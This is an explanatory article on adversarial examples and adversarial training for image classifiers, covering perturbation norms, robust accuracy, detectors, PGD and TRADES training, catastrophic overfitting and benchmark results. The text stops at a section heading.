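# Adversarial training and how detectable the remaining failures are

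## Adversarial examples and the terms used to measure them

An adversarial example is an input that someone has deliberately altered so that a machine learning model gets it wrong, although the right answer has not changed. The usual illustration, which also appears in *Most Convolutional Networks Suffer from Small Adversarial Perturbations* (2026), starts with a photograph of a panda. An image classifier (a model that sorts pictures into a fixed list of categories) labels the photograph correctly until an attacker adds a faint pattern to it. A person still sees the same panda, but the classifier gives a different answer, which is "gibbon" in the survey *Adversarial Training* (Zhao, Zhang and colleagues, 2024). The difference between the altered input and the original is called the perturbation. Adversarial training defends a model by attacking it during training and teaching it the right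 answers for the inputs that fooled it.

The problem is older than modern neural networks. The US standards institute, NIST (2025), traces early cases to a 1988 paper by Kearns and Li, and to 2004, when two groups of researchers showed how to get spam past simple filters. In 2013 two teams independently found an effective general method, which uses the model's own gradients to decide how to change the input. Biggio, Corona and colleagues described their work in *Evasion attacks against machine learning at test time*, which went online in 2017. Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013) coined the term "adversarial examples" in *Intriguing properties of neural networks* and produced one for every image they tried.

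### Scores, margins and boundaries

A classifier computes a score for each category and answers with the category that has the highest score. Most neural networks pass the scores through a function called softmax, which turns them into values between zero and one that sum to one, so that people can treat them as probabilities (Carlini and Wagner, 2016, *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks*). For example, if a picture's scores are 4.0 for "cat", 2.5 for "dog" and −1.0 for "frog", softmax turns them into about 81%, 18% and half a percent. The score margin is the highest score minus the second-highest score, which is 1.5 in this example.

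Every possible image is a point in a space with one dimension per pixel value, and the classifier divides this space into regions, one per category. *Adversarial Learning in Statistical Classification* (Miller, Xiang and Kesidis, 2019) defines the decision boundary between two categories as the set of points where both tie for the highest score. The score margin there is zero. An attack on a correctly classified image has to push it across such a boundary.

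The score margin is a difference between scores, while the distance to the boundary is the amount the input must change to reach it. If the scores change steeply, a large margin can disappear within a very short distance. The scores also need not be nearly tied once an image has crossed the boundary. *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy, 2014) describes adversarial examples as inputs that the model misclassifies with high confidence.

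### How large is a perturbation?

Researchers measure the size of a perturbation δ with a norm, and two norms matter most here. The L∞ norm is the largest change to any single pixel value, max |δᵢ|, where δᵢ is the change to the i-th value. The L2 norm is straight-line distance, which is the square root of the sum of the squared changes, √(Σ δᵢ²).

CIFAR-10 is a standard collection of 60,000 small colour images in ten categories. Each image has 32 × 32 pixels with three colour values per pixel, or 3,072 values in total. Image files usually store each value as a whole number from 0 to 255, and researchers rescale these to run from 0 to 1, which is why this literature uses fractions such as 8/255. *Salient Information Preserving Adversarial Training Improves Clean and Robust Accuracy* (Redgrave and Czajka, 2025) gives 8/255 in L∞ as the typical limit on an attack. This limit allows an attacker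 to move every one of the 3,072 values up or down by at most 8 steps out of 255, about 3% of the full range.

A change of 8/255 measures 0.031 in L∞, whether the attacker changes one value or all of them. In L2, the size also depends on how many values change. Changing one value by 8/255 still gives 0.031, but changing all 3,072 gives √3072 × 8/255, or about 1.74. Changing every value by 8/255 in a larger image of 224 × 224 pixels gives about 12.2, so an L2 figure means little without the image size.

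The two norms can also rank the same two changes in opposite order. Switching one value from fully off to fully on measures 1.0 in both norms. That is smaller than the faint 8/255 pattern over the whole CIFAR-10 image when measured by L2, but about 32 times as large when measured by L∞. Carlini and Wagner caution that no such measure matches human perception perfectly, so a "larger" perturbation is not necessarily one that people are more likely to notice.

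### Minimum perturbation, budget and robust accuracy

The minimum perturbation of an input is the size of the smallest change that makes the model wrong. For a model f and an input x with correct answer y, it is the minimum of ‖δ‖ over all δ for which f(x + δ) ≠ y. This is the distance from x to the decision boundary, or zero if the model already gets x wrong.

Researchers usually can't compute the exact size of the minimum perturbation for a neural network. Szegedy and colleagues looked for the smallest L2 change that produces a chosen wrong label while keeping all pixel values between 0 and 1, but they used an approximate search. A successful attack of size 1.2 proves that the minimum is at most 1.2, but a change of size 0.9 might also work. Showing that no smaller change works requires a mathematical proof, an approach that Carlini and Wagner describe as sound but much harder in practice.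 Most published "minimum" perturbations are therefore the smallest that a particular attack found, and a better attack can find smaller ones.

An adversarial perturbation causes errors because of its direction, and a random direction is almost never harmful. Szegedy and colleagues tested networks on MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, and measured the size of a change as the root-mean-square change per pixel. Perturbations averaging 0.058 made one small network misclassify every image. Random noise of size 0.1 caused that network no errors, and noise of size 0.3 caused errors on only 5% of images.

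An evaluation can fix in advance how much an attacker may change an input, a limit called the budget and written ε, instead of measuring how large a change the attacker needs. In *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness*, Carlini, Athalye and colleagues (2019) count an altered input as a valid adversarial example if it lies within ε of a natural input and the model misclassifies it. The limit is based on the assumption that a change this small does not change the correct answer. Robust accuracy is the share of test inputs that the model still classifies correctly under the strongest attack tried within the budget.

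An input survives a budget of ε exactly when its minimum perturbation is larger than ε. Suppose five images have minimum perturbations of 0, 1, 3, 9 and 12, in units of 1/255. Accuracy without any attack is 80%, because the model gets the first image wrong. Robust accuracy is 60% at a budget of 2/255 and 40% at 8/255. A single robust accuracy figure therefore gives the share of inputs whose minimum perturbation exceeds one budget, but not by how much. Like measured minimum perturbations, measured robust accuracy can only fall when someone tries a stronger attack.

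Carlini and colleagues admit that limits of this kind match real threats poorly, where an attacker may be free to rotate a picture or put a sticker on a road sign. They defend using such limits by arguing that a model that fails against small, well-defined changes will almost certainly fail against realistic ones too.

### What the attacker knows

A white-box attacker has the model's weights, the numbers set by training, and can use them to compute the gradient, which shows the direction to change each pixel value to increase the model's error and how fast the error would rise. A black-box attacker can only send inputs and see the model's answers, sometimes with scores. Hiding the weights gives limited protection because, with enough queries, an attacker can estimate the gradient, or can train a substitute model, attack it, and try the resulting images on the target. The substitute method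 can work because adversarial examples often carry over from one model to another.

An adaptive attacker knows of the defence and designs the attack around it. In *On Detecting Adversarial Perturbations*, Metzen, Genewein and colleagues (2017) built such an attacker against their own system, an image classifier with a small second network that estimates the probability that an input is adversarial. Each step of the attack combines two gradients, one that increases the classifier's error and one that lowers the second network's estimate. A weight between 0 and 1 sets the balance between the two gradients.

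Researchers disagree about whether defenders must assume that attackers know this much. Carlini and colleagues insist that they must, citing the rule from cryptography that a system should stay secure even when its design is public. They see no justification for studying attackers who are unaware of the defence. Miller and colleagues think this is too strict for detectors. They argue that attackers can learn about a classifier from its answers but may have no way to query the detector, and that only an insider would have full knowledge of it. That may be right for a detector that raises a silent alarm, but it is much less convincing for a system that openly refuses inputs, because attackers can learn something about the detector from every refusal. Miller and colleagues themselves advise against returning a "don't know" to a possible attacker for this reason.

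### Detectors and their errors

A detector is a rule that rejects suspicious inputs instead of classifying them. *Detecting Adversarial Examples Is (Nearly) As Hard As Classifying Them* (Tramèr, 2022) treats a detector as a classifier with one extra output, "rejected". The detector's true positive rate is the share of successful attacks it rejects, and its false positive rate is the share of clean (unmodified) inputs it rejects. Most detectors compute a suspicion score and compare it with a threshold. A stricter threshold raises both rates, so neither is informative on its own.

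Miller and colleagues cite a detector that caught 81% of the attacks in a test on CIFAR-10, with a false positive rate of 28%. At those rates, if a service received 1,000 images, ten of them successful attacks, the detector would stop about eight of the attacks and reject about 277 ordinary images.

A detector that rejects every input has a perfect true positive rate but is useless because it never gives an answer. Tramèr's definition of success excludes such a detector. Under this definition, a system succeeds on an input only if it answers the clean version correctly and either rejects or correctly answers every altered version within the budget.

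The true positive rate covers only attacks that succeed against the model. If an attacker alters a picture of a panda and the model still answers "panda", the attack has failed and the detector has nothing to catch. If the model withstands 600 of 1,000 attacks, the true positive rate is measured on the other 400. Metzen and colleagues instead trained their detector to tell altered images from genuine ones, and labelled every image produced by an attack as adversarial, whether or not it fooled the classifier. In the view of Miller and colleagues, it is worth knowing about an attack in high-stakes settings even when it fails. That is reasonable, but the detection rate for all attacks is a different quantity from the rate for successful ones, and the gap between the two widens as a model learns to resist more attacks.

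### Two senses of detecting a failure

So far, detection has meant rejecting a bad input while the system is in use. Metzen and colleagues had this purpose in mind when they suggested that a semi-autonomous machine could switch off its autopilot and call for a human if it detects a manipulated input.

Detecting a failure can also mean finding a weakness by testing, before anyone relies on the system. Biggio and colleagues presented their attack partly as a way for designers to see how well a classifier withstands evasion and choose a better one. Random testing can easily miss rare failures. Carlini and colleagues give the example of a system that fails once in a billion cases. A million random trials would have just under a 0.1% chance of revealing the fault. A deliberate attack searches for the failure directly and may find it quickly.

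Finding a weakness in advance and detecting the inputs that exploit it are separate abilities. A weakness might be very hard to find even though any monitor would immediately block those inputs.

### The argument from larger perturbations

One natural hope for adversarial training is that any attacks still working against the model in use will be easier to detect than the ones that worked before. An attacker has to change an input more before the trained model makes a mistake, and larger changes are easier to notice.

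Miller and colleagues nearly state this in full. They observe that if an attacker needs a large perturbation to defeat a robust classifier, a person may be able to see it, and they argue separately that larger perturbations are easier for automatic detectors to catch.

The argument depends on two claims. The first is that adversarial training enlarges the model's minimum perturbation, measured in a stated norm. The second is that a larger perturbation is easier to notice, which depends on whether the observer is a person looking at the picture, a statistical test on the input, a threshold on the model's confidence, or a detector that estimates the input's distance from the decision boundary.

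## How adversarial training generates and uses its examples

Adversarial training alternates between attacking a model and correcting it. Early versions attacked with a single gradient step, and the resulting models often failed against attackers who took more steps. Most later work builds on a stronger version that Mądry, Makelov and colleagues presented in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks* (2018, first circulated in 2017). They defined what a robust model should achieve and derived the training method from that definition.

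### The min-max objective

Ordinary training adjusts the weights θ to make the average loss small. The loss L(θ, x, y) measures how badly the model does on input x with correct answer y. It is usually cross-entropy, the negative natural logarithm of the probability the model assigns to the correct answer. If the model assigns 81% to "cat" for a picture of a cat, the loss is 0.21, and at 45% the loss is 0.80.

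Mądry and colleagues let an attacker change each input before the model sees it:

min over θ of E[ max over ‖δ‖ ≤ ε of L(θ, x + δ, y) ]

E stands for the average over the data. The inner maximisation is an attack, which finds the perturbation within the budget that makes the loss largest for each input. The outer minimisation is training, which adjusts the weights to make the average of these worst-case losses as small as possible. The correct answer y stays the same throughout.

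If the worst-case loss for an input is small enough, no attack within the budget can succeed on it. In practice, training uses the worst perturbation that a particular attack finds, so a weak attack makes the model look safer than it is.

Mądry and colleagues trace the form of the objective to the statistician Abraham Wald's work from 1939 onwards. Three groups had already applied it to adversarial examples in 2015, but they approximated the inner maximum with weak attacks, most of which took a single step.

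### One training step

A training step starts with a batch of images, often 128, and their correct labels. The training program holds the weights fixed and attacks each image. It then holds the altered images fixed, pairs them with their original labels, and adjusts the weights to reduce the loss on those images. The program attacks the next batch using the updated weights, and it repeats this cycle for many epochs, or full passes through the training set.

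The weight update holds the altered images fixed, even though changing the weights also changes which perturbation is worst. Danskin's theorem, a classic result in optimisation, justifies this for smooth functions by showing that the gradient computed at the worst perturbation gives a direction that lowers the worst-case loss. Common networks aren't smooth everywhere and the attack finds only an approximate maximum, so the theorem doesn't strictly apply, but the loss on adversarial examples still fell steadily when Mądry and colleagues trained this way.

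The simplest attack is the fast gradient sign method (FGSM) of Goodfellow and colleagues:

x′ = x + ε · sign(∇ₓ L(θ, x, y))

FGSM keeps only the sign of the gradient ∇ₓL and moves each pixel value up or down by the full budget. With a budget of 8/255, a pixel value of 100 becomes either 92 or 108. This step would give the exact worst case if the loss were linear in the pixel values. Over larger distances the loss usually curves, so the best direction at the start may be a poor one further along.

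Projected gradient descent (PGD) deals with the curvature by taking smaller steps and recomputing the gradient after each:

xₜ₊₁ = Proj( xₜ + α · sign(∇ₓ L(θ, xₜ, y)) )

Here α is the step size, and Proj moves any value outside the budget back to the nearest edge. PGD usually starts from a random point within the budget. If the pixel whose original value is 100 starts at 103 and the step size is 2, it might go to 105, then 107, then 109, which the projection cuts back to 108. If the gradient changes sign there, the next step takes it to 106.

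For CIFAR-10, Mądry and colleagues trained on attacks that took seven steps of 2/255 within a budget of 8/255. Seven steps can cover 14/255, almost twice the budget, so the attack can change direction along the way. For MNIST's handwritten digits, they used 40 steps of 0.01 and a budget of 0.3. Ten steps of 2/255 have since become common for CIFAR-10.

Mądry and colleagues tested whether PGD misses much worse perturbations by restarting it from 100,000 random points around each of several test images. The restarts ended at many different perturbations, but the final losses for each image were close together, with no extreme outliers. This is good evidence that one run of PGD finds roughly the highest loss that gradient-based attacks can reach. They acknowledged that it doesn't rule out a rare, much worse perturbation that gradients don't lead to.

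### Why the attacks have to be fresh

An adversarial attack exploits the weaknesses of particular weights, and training changes the weights. Adversarial training therefore generates new examples throughout training, even though generating one set beforehand and reusing it would take much less computation.

An attack can lose much of its strength when it is computed on a network with different weights. Mądry and colleagues' adversarially trained CIFAR-10 network classified 87.3% of clean images correctly. A seven-step PGD attack computed on the network itself cut this to 50.0%. When they computed the same attack on a separately trained copy, also adversarially trained, accuracy fell only to 64.2%. When they computed it on an ordinarily trained copy, accuracy was 86.0%, so the attack had almost no effect. Similarly, a model trained on a fixed set of adversarial examples generated before training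 would probably handle those examples well but remain vulnerable to attacks on its current weights.

Networks may also memorise the attacked images they train on. Both the MNIST network and the wider CIFAR-10 network reached 100% accuracy on attacked training images, even though PGD started from a new random point each time an image was reused. A fixed set of attacked images would be even easier to memorise. For similar reasons, Metzen and colleagues generated new attacks while training their detector.

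There is a workable compromise, which Zhao and colleagues describe in their survey. The program stores the perturbation from the previous epoch and uses it as the starting point for a new gradient step:

δ_new = δ_old + α · sign(∇L(θ, x + δ_old, y))

Some adversarial training methods reuse earlier perturbations as starting points but compute the gradient with the current weights. Storing these perturbations can take a lot of memory. In *FastAT Benchmark* (Pan and Yao, 2026), one such method used 18.6 GB on Tiny-ImageNet, a collection of small photographs, while plain FGSM training used 4.6 GB.

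### Adversarial images alone, mixtures and TRADES

Goodfellow and colleagues gave equal weight to the clean image and its altered version. Mądry and colleagues later trained on adversarial images only. Their training still accounts for clean images, because making no change is always within the budget, so the true worst-case loss is never lower than the loss on the clean image.

TRADES, which Zhang and colleagues introduced in 2019, separates two goals. The model should answer the clean image correctly, and its answer should change little when someone alters the image:

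L(θ, x, y) + β · max over ‖δ‖ ≤ ε of KL( f(x), f(x + δ) )

Here f(x) stands for the model's probabilities. KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far one set of probabilities is from another, and is zero when they match. The weight β sets how much a stable answer matters relative to a correct one. The attack searches for the perturbation that changes the probabilities most, and the correct label appears only in the term for the clean image.

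Suppose a model chooses between "cat" and "dog". It gives "cat" a probability of 81% for a clean picture of a cat, and 45% after an attack. Training on the adversarial image alone gives a loss of 0.80. Averaging that with the clean loss of 0.21 gives 0.50. TRADES adds β times a divergence of 0.27 to the clean loss, which makes about 1.58 when β is 5. If the model had misclassified the clean picture as a dog, the TRADES penalty would still push it to give the same wrong answer for the altered version, while the clean loss would push it towards "cat".

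A higher β usually raises robust accuracy and lowers clean accuracy, but the best setting depends on the network. In *Vision Transformers Beat WideResNets on Small Scale Datasets Adversarial Robustness*, Wu, Song and colleagues (2025) trained transformers, a type of network better known from language models, to classify CIFAR-10 images. Raising β from 2 to 6 lowered clean accuracy from 95.2% to 93.1% and also lowered robust accuracy slightly, from 71.2% to 70.7%. In earlier work on WideResNets, the convolutional networks most common in this field, robust accuracy was highest at β = 5.

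### The cost of many steps

Each PGD step needs one forward and one backward pass through the network. Mądry and colleagues therefore estimate that k-step training takes k + 1 times as much computation as ordinary training, or eight times as much for seven steps. For ten steps, Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024), in *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*, give a figure of about nine times, slightly lower than the eleven this formula predicts. One likely reason is that the attack needs gradients only for the pixels, which takes less computation than also finding gradients for the weights.

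Because PGD training takes so much computation, researchers have returned to one-step training. Pan and Yao compared PGD training with more than 20 methods that need less computation, using the same network design for every method on a given dataset and no extra data. The table gives some of their CIFAR-10 results, each averaged over three runs. Robust accuracy here is accuracy under AutoAttack, a standard set of four attacks that needs no tuning, at a perturbation budget of 8/255.

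| Training method | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy | Training time |
|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM | 69.2% | 37.3% | 33 min |
| FGSM with a random start | 77.7% | 43.1% | 32 min |
| "Free" training, which reuses gradients | 75.2% | 44.3% | 33 min |
| LIET (one-step, without label information) | 80.7% | 50.0% | 43 min |
| NuAT (one-step, with a penalty on changed answers) | 81.0% | 50.1% | 49 min |
| PGD | 85.4% | 44.3% | 116 min |
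| PGD with averaged weights | 82.4% | 50.5% | 117 min |

The best one-step methods come within half a point of the best PGD result in less than half the time. They also beat plain PGD training by almost six points, but that comparison overstates their advantage, because averaging the weights over the course of PGD training closes the gap and adds about a minute.

### Catastrophic overfitting

One-step training can fail suddenly. The model keeps resisting the one-step attack it trains on, but its accuracy under PGD drops to almost zero. *Fast is better than free* (2020) introduced the name "catastrophic overfitting" for this failure. In one comparison in *Understanding and Improving Fast Adversarial Training* (2020), models trained with FGSM to the end of the schedule had 0.00% robust accuracy, compared with 50.48% for models trained with ten-step PGD. Plain FGSM does better in Pan and Yao's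 table because they kept the version of each model that did best against PGD on held-out images, which may be one from before the collapse.

Pan (2026), in *Catastrophic Overfitting is Weight Drift the Training Loss Cannot See*, recorded the collapse in an FGSM run on CIFAR-10, where accuracy under ten-step PGD fell from 45% to 0.5% within one epoch. Pan then repeated the training and saved the weights every 100 batches. Between two consecutive saves, accuracy under PGD fell from 44% to 11%, while accuracy on clean images rose from 73% to 80%.

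Before the collapse, the FGSM and PGD perturbations pointed in similar directions, with a cosine of 0.82 between them (1 means the same direction and 0 means unrelated). Afterwards the cosine was 0.00. The model still made errors on images close to its training images, but the gradient at the starting point no longer led to them. FGSM therefore stopped finding errors, and the model was in effect training on harmless images, which would also explain the rise in clean accuracy.

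Even an attack with several steps can miss the problem. After the collapse, a model had 86% robust accuracy against three-step PGD, but ten-step PGD could defeat it. An evaluator who relied on the three-step attack would greatly overestimate the smallest perturbation that fools the model.

During the collapse, images with a small score margin in the healthy model tended to fail first. About 16% of the previously robust images failed at least 100 batches before the median one. In a separately trained model, images failed in a moderately similar order (rank correlation of 0.48).

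Most remedies change the attack or the loss. *SORA* (2026), a paper on low-compute attacks for training, groups them by strategy, including added randomness and step sizes that adapt during training. A random start helps, but often only temporarily. In *Prior-Guided Adversarial Initialization for Fast Adversarial Training* (2022), it delayed the collapse on CIFAR-10 from about epoch 20 to epoch 70. It also works less well at larger perturbation budgets. At 16/255, *Understanding and Improving Fast Adversarial Training* reports 22.2% robust accuracy for FGSM with a random start and 30.7% for ten-step PGD. That paper's explanation for why a random start helps is that it makes the average perturbation shorter, and the loss is closer to linear over a shorter distance.

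In Pan's own remedy, the training program keeps a running average of the weights, which changes little when the weights suddenly drift. If accuracy under PGD on held-out images falls more than eight points below its best value, the program replaces the current weights with the average. Pan's one-step method collapsed in two of four CIFAR-10 runs without this rule and in none of four runs with it. Robust accuracy with the rule averaged 50.45%.

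Four runs are too few to show that the remedy is reliable, and Pan calculates that they are consistent with a collapse rate as high as 53%. The remedy is also sensitive to when the reset happens. In one run, a threshold of ten points instead of eight triggered the reset one epoch later, when the damage had already partly affected the average, and the model finished at 7.9%. The rule cannot fix plain FGSM training either, because there the average drifts with the weights.

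### Robust accuracy since 2017

Mądry and colleagues published their results when attackers were quickly breaking most proposed defences. FGSM cut the accuracy of their ordinarily trained MNIST network from 99.2% to 6.4%. The adversarially trained one was still 89.3% accurate under the strongest attack they tried, which used 100 steps and 20 random restarts. Their adversarially trained CIFAR-10 network was 45.8% accurate under 20-step PGD. They also publicly challenged others to attack the networks. The best black-box attack submitted against the MNIST network cut its accuracy to about 93%, slightly lower than their own black-box attacks had. No submission against the CIFAR-10 network had done better than their own attack by the time they published.

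Later testing has largely confirmed the CIFAR-10 figure. RobustBench, a public leaderboard, tests models with AutoAttack and records any stronger attack that researchers report. It lists a network from the same work at 44.04% and an ordinarily trained network at 0.0%.

A network that resists every attack on its training images, but fewer than half of the attacks on new ones, may need more training images. CIFAR-10 provides only 50,000, so researchers have added synthetic ones from diffusion models, which generate images by gradually removing noise.

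Wu and colleagues varied the share of synthetic images while keeping the rest of their training the same. With only real CIFAR-10 images, their transformer reached 77.2% clean accuracy and 56.9% under 40-step PGD. When 90% of the images were synthetic, both figures rose by about 17 points, to 94.4% and 73.8%. The benefit is probably smaller for other designs, because transformers need more data than most networks.

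As of April 2026, the top entry on RobustBench for CIFAR-10 at 8/255 was a WideResNet by Bartoldson and colleagues, with 73.71% robust accuracy and 93.68% clean accuracy. They trained it using ten-step PGD and TRADES with β = 5, on 300 million synthetic images, 6,000 times the size of the original training set. They mixed in one real image for every seven synthetic ones. Another of their models, trained only on synthetic images, reached 71.7% robust accuracy.

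The highest published robust accuracy is slightly above the leaderboard's best. Wu and colleagues report 74.97% robust accuracy under AutoAttack and 95.76% clean accuracy for their largest transformer, which RobustBench did not list. AutoAttack results sometimes fall when someone designs an attack for a particular model. The leaderboard's second-place model scored 75.28% under AutoAttack but 73.10% under an attack tailored to it. That model has an added component that interferes with gradients. Wu and colleagues use a standard transformer, so there is less reason to expect a similar drop.

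Pan and Yao argue that using hundreds of millions of generated images can blur the distinction between training and test data and make robustness look better than it is. Their benchmark therefore bans synthetic data, and its best CIFAR-10 result is 50.5%. RobustBench lists a network of similar size, trained on 100 million synthetic images, at 58.5%. The training recipes also differ in other ways, so the eight-point difference is only a rough estimate of how much the synthetic images help.

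Progress in robust accuracy has slowed, with the best RobustBench entry from 2018 at 44%, the best from 2020 at 66%, and the best from 2024 at 74%. Bartoldson and colleagues trained hundreds of models of different sizes to predict the effect of more computing. They expect robust accuracy to level off near 90% even with unlimited data of perfect quality. Reaching 90% would take about 10³⁰ arithmetic operations, roughly a billion times what their best model needed. They attribute the ceiling largely to attacks that change an image so much that its original label no longer fits.

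### The loss of clean accuracy

Adversarial training usually makes a model worse at classifying unaltered images. The wide CIFAR-10 network of Mądry and colleagues classified 95.2% of them correctly after ordinary training and 87.3% after PGD training. They suggest that the task is harder because the model has to give the same answer throughout the region around each image, which takes a more complicated boundary and a larger network. The very small networks they trained against PGD learned nothing useful.

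In *VanillaBench*, Bunzel (2026) measured this loss for 186 models from RobustBench by comparing them with ordinarily trained models of the same or a similar design. On CIFAR-10, the average loss was 7.6 percentage points for models trained to withstand L∞ changes of 8/255 and 3.5 points for the easier target of an L2 budget of 0.5. On CIFAR-100, which has 100 categories instead of ten, the average was 17.5 points. Only two models did better than their ordinary counterparts, each by about 0.4 points.

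About half of these comparisons use a related design because nobody had published a figure for the exact one. With only the exact matches, the CIFAR-10 average changes little, to 7.9 points, but the CIFAR-100 average falls to 14.0. The gap for the top model on the leaderboard also depends on the comparison. Its 93.68% is about one point below the ordinary network that RobustBench lists, but nearly six points below the best ordinary classifiers, which reach 99.5%.

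The loss isn't inevitable, at least on small problems with little data. *Adversarial Robustness of Time-Series Classification for Crystal Collimator Alignment* (Fink, Fernandez Adiego and colleagues, 2026) concerns a classifier at CERN, the European particle physics laboratory. The Large Hadron Collider uses bent crystals to steer stray particles away from the beam. Operators rotate each crystal to find the right angle, and the classifier helps them by reading signals from two radiation monitors. Its developers had only 1,689 labelled examples.

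The researchers first had to ensure that their attacks produced signals that could occur in practice. The system rescales every signal before classifying it, and an attack that ignores this step can produce inputs that rescaling a real signal would never produce. One such attack appeared to reduce robust accuracy to 9.5%, but accuracy was 76.7% when the team passed the same altered signals through the full system.

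Fink and colleagues then trained the finished classifier further on PGD examples, generated afresh against its current weights. Robust accuracy rose from 87.2% to 91.9% at the smallest of three budgets and from 39.2% to 57.8% at the largest. Clean accuracy also rose, from 93.9% to 94.3%, but with 296 test signals the increase amounts to one more correct answer. This is better evidence that clean accuracy did not fall than that it improved. They suggest that the altered signals served as additional training data, which could help a classifier with so few real examples.

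## Why a larger perturbation is needed after training

Adversarial training lowers a model's loss on the worst inputs within a fixed perturbation budget. This often also moves the decision boundary further from each input, though the two effects are not quite the same. For a linear classifier, the exact relationship between them can be derived with simple algebra. For deep networks the relationship is looser, and for some inputs it doesn't hold.

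### A linear classifier

A linear classifier with two categories, +1 and −1, multiplies each input value xᵢ by a weight wᵢ, adds the results and a constant b, and outputs the sign of the total. Its score is y(w·x + b), where y is the correct category. The score is positive when the classifier is right and zero on the decision boundary.

Changing xᵢ by δᵢ changes the score by y·wᵢ·δᵢ. An attacker with an L∞ budget of ε therefore does the most damage by moving every value by the full ε, each in whichever direction lowers the score. The move at position i takes away ε|wᵢ|, and all the moves together take away ε‖w‖₁, where ‖w‖₁ = Σ|wᵢ| is the L1 norm of the weights. This is the change that FGSM makes. The attack succeeds once ε‖w‖₁ reaches the original score, so

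minimum L∞ perturbation = y(w·x + b) / ‖w‖₁

The same algebra gives the worst-case loss. If ℓ is a loss that falls as the score rises, such as log(1 + e^(−score)), then

max over ‖δ‖∞ ≤ ε of the loss = ℓ( y(w·x + b) − ε‖w‖₁ )

Adversarial training of a linear classifier is ordinary training with ε‖w‖₁ subtracted from every score. If d is the minimum perturbation, the reduced score equals ‖w‖₁(d − ε).

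Doubling all the weights doubles both the score and ‖w‖₁, so the ordinary loss falls but d stays the same. Ordinary training can therefore keep reducing its loss without moving the boundary. In adversarial training, doubling the weights raises the loss on any input with d below ε, because the reduced score is negative and doubling moves it further below zero. Shrinking the weights brings the reduced score closer to zero, but the score becomes positive only if d rises above ε.

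If the formula is right, a direct penalty on ‖w‖₁ should also help, even without attacks during training. Goodfellow and colleagues reported a 99% error rate for a linear classifier that sorts handwritten 3s from 7s, under an FGSM attack with a budget of 0.25. In *Adversarial Training Versus Weight Decay*, Galloway, Tanay and Taylor (2018) trained the same kind of classifier with weight decay, a penalty on large weights. Penalising the L1 norm cut the error rate under attack to 43%, while an equally weighted penalty on the L2 norm cut it to 64%. The error rate on clean images rose from 1.6% to about 4%.

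### One strong feature and a hundred weak ones

Suppose every input has one strong feature of size 1 and 100 weak features of size 0.1, all of which agree with the label. With all weights equal to 1 and no constant term, the score is 1 + 100 × 0.1 = 11 and ‖w‖₁ is 101. The minimum L∞ perturbation is 11/101, or about 0.11. An attack of this size lowers the strong feature only from 1 to 0.89, but it pushes each weak feature slightly below zero, and together the weak features cancel the strong one.

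When the classifier is trained at ε = 0.2, each unit of weight on the strong feature contributes 1 − 0.2 = 0.8 to the score after the attack. Each unit on a weak feature contributes 0.1 − 0.2 = −0.1, and a negative weight would contribute −0.3 per unit. Training therefore drives the weights on the weak features to zero. The classifier then uses only the strong feature, and the minimum L∞ perturbation rises to 1, about nine times its earlier value.

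The minimum L2 perturbation is the score divided by the L2 norm of the weights. Before training it was 11/√101, or about 1.09, and after training it is 1. Training therefore made the classifier much harder to fool with small changes to every feature, but slightly easier to fool with perturbations measured in L2.

Equal weights are an arbitrary choice, and ordinary training would produce different ones. Gradient descent from zero adds to each weight in proportion to the size of its feature, so the strong weight becomes ten times as large as each weak one. Adversarial training adds to each weight in proportion to what is left of its feature after the attack. The table gives the resulting minimum perturbations.

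| How the weights arise | Strong weight : weak weight | Minimum L∞ perturbation | Minimum L2 perturbation |
|---|---|---|---|
| All set equal | 1 : 1 | 0.11 | 1.09 |
| Ordinary training | 10 : 1 | 0.18 | 1.41 |
| L∞ training at ε = 0.05 | 19 : 1 | 0.24 | 1.35 |
| L∞ training at ε = 0.2 | 1 : 0 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

A budget of 0.05 is smaller than the weak features, so they stay useful and the gain is modest. The gain jumps when the budget exceeds their size, and the L2 figure is then almost a third lower than with ordinary training.

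Real features are noisy, and *Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy* (Tsipras, Santurkar and colleagues, 2018) analyses a noisy version of this problem. The strong feature is +1 or −1 and matches the label in, say, 95% of cases. Each of the d weak features is a random number with a standard deviation of 1 and a mean that lies a small distance η from zero, on the correct side. With 10,000 weak features and η = 0.04, a classifier that averages them is right more than 99% of the time, because the noise cancels out. An attacker who shifts each weak feature by 0.08 towards the wrong side reverses all the means, and accuracy drops below 1%.

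Tsipras and colleagues proved that a linear classifier that minimises the worst-case loss relies on the strong feature instead. It is right on 95% of inputs, with or without an attack, for any L∞ budget below 1. The minimum perturbation has therefore grown more than twelvefold for most inputs, but for the other 5% it is now zero, because the classifier gets them wrong even without an attack. In this problem, dropping the features that were informative but easy to alter both lowered clean accuracy and increased the minimum perturbation.

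They found a similar pattern in linear classifiers for MNIST's handwritten digits. An ordinarily trained classifier put weight even on pixels with little connection to the label, while the adversarially trained one ignored pixels whose connection was too weak. Ordinary training on only the pixels well connected to the label also produced a robust classifier.

### Why the norm matters

The formula changes with the norm because each norm limits the attacker differently. In L∞, the attacker can change every value at once, so the effect of the attack depends on the sum of the weights' absolute values. The best defence is to concentrate weight on a few strong features. In L2, changing many values uses up more of the budget, so spreading weight over many features does less harm.

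Training against L2 attacks may not enlarge a linear classifier's L2 minimum perturbation. Liu, Huang and colleagues (2021), in *On the Impact of Hard Adversarial Instances on Overfitting in Adversarial Training*, considered data that a linear classifier can separate even under attack. They proved that gradient descent on L2 attacks converges to the weight direction that maximizes the smallest L2 distance from any training point to the boundary. Earlier work had proved the same for ordinary training. In the worked example, both kinds of training end with a smallest distance of 1.41.

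Robustness in one norm guarantees some robustness in another, but often very little. A perturbation with an L2 size of 0.031 cannot change any single value by more than 0.031, so a model that withstands every L∞ change of 8/255 (about 0.031) also withstands every L2 change of 0.031. That is a tiny fraction of the L2 size that an L∞ attack of 8/255 can reach on a CIFAR-10 image, which is 1.74. Conversely, resisting every L2 change of 0.5 guarantees resistance only to L∞ changes of up to about 2.3/255.

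Attacks that change only a few values can even become easier. In the worked example with equal weights, an attacker who may alter only one feature has to change it by 11. After L∞ training at 0.2, changing the strong feature by 1 is enough. Galloway and colleagues argue that adversarial training tends to make a model more vulnerable to kinds of change it did not train on. They list several known weaknesses of the MNIST network that Mądry and colleagues trained to resist L∞ attacks, including vulnerability to flipping five pixels and to adding a constant to every pixel.

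### From linear models to deep networks

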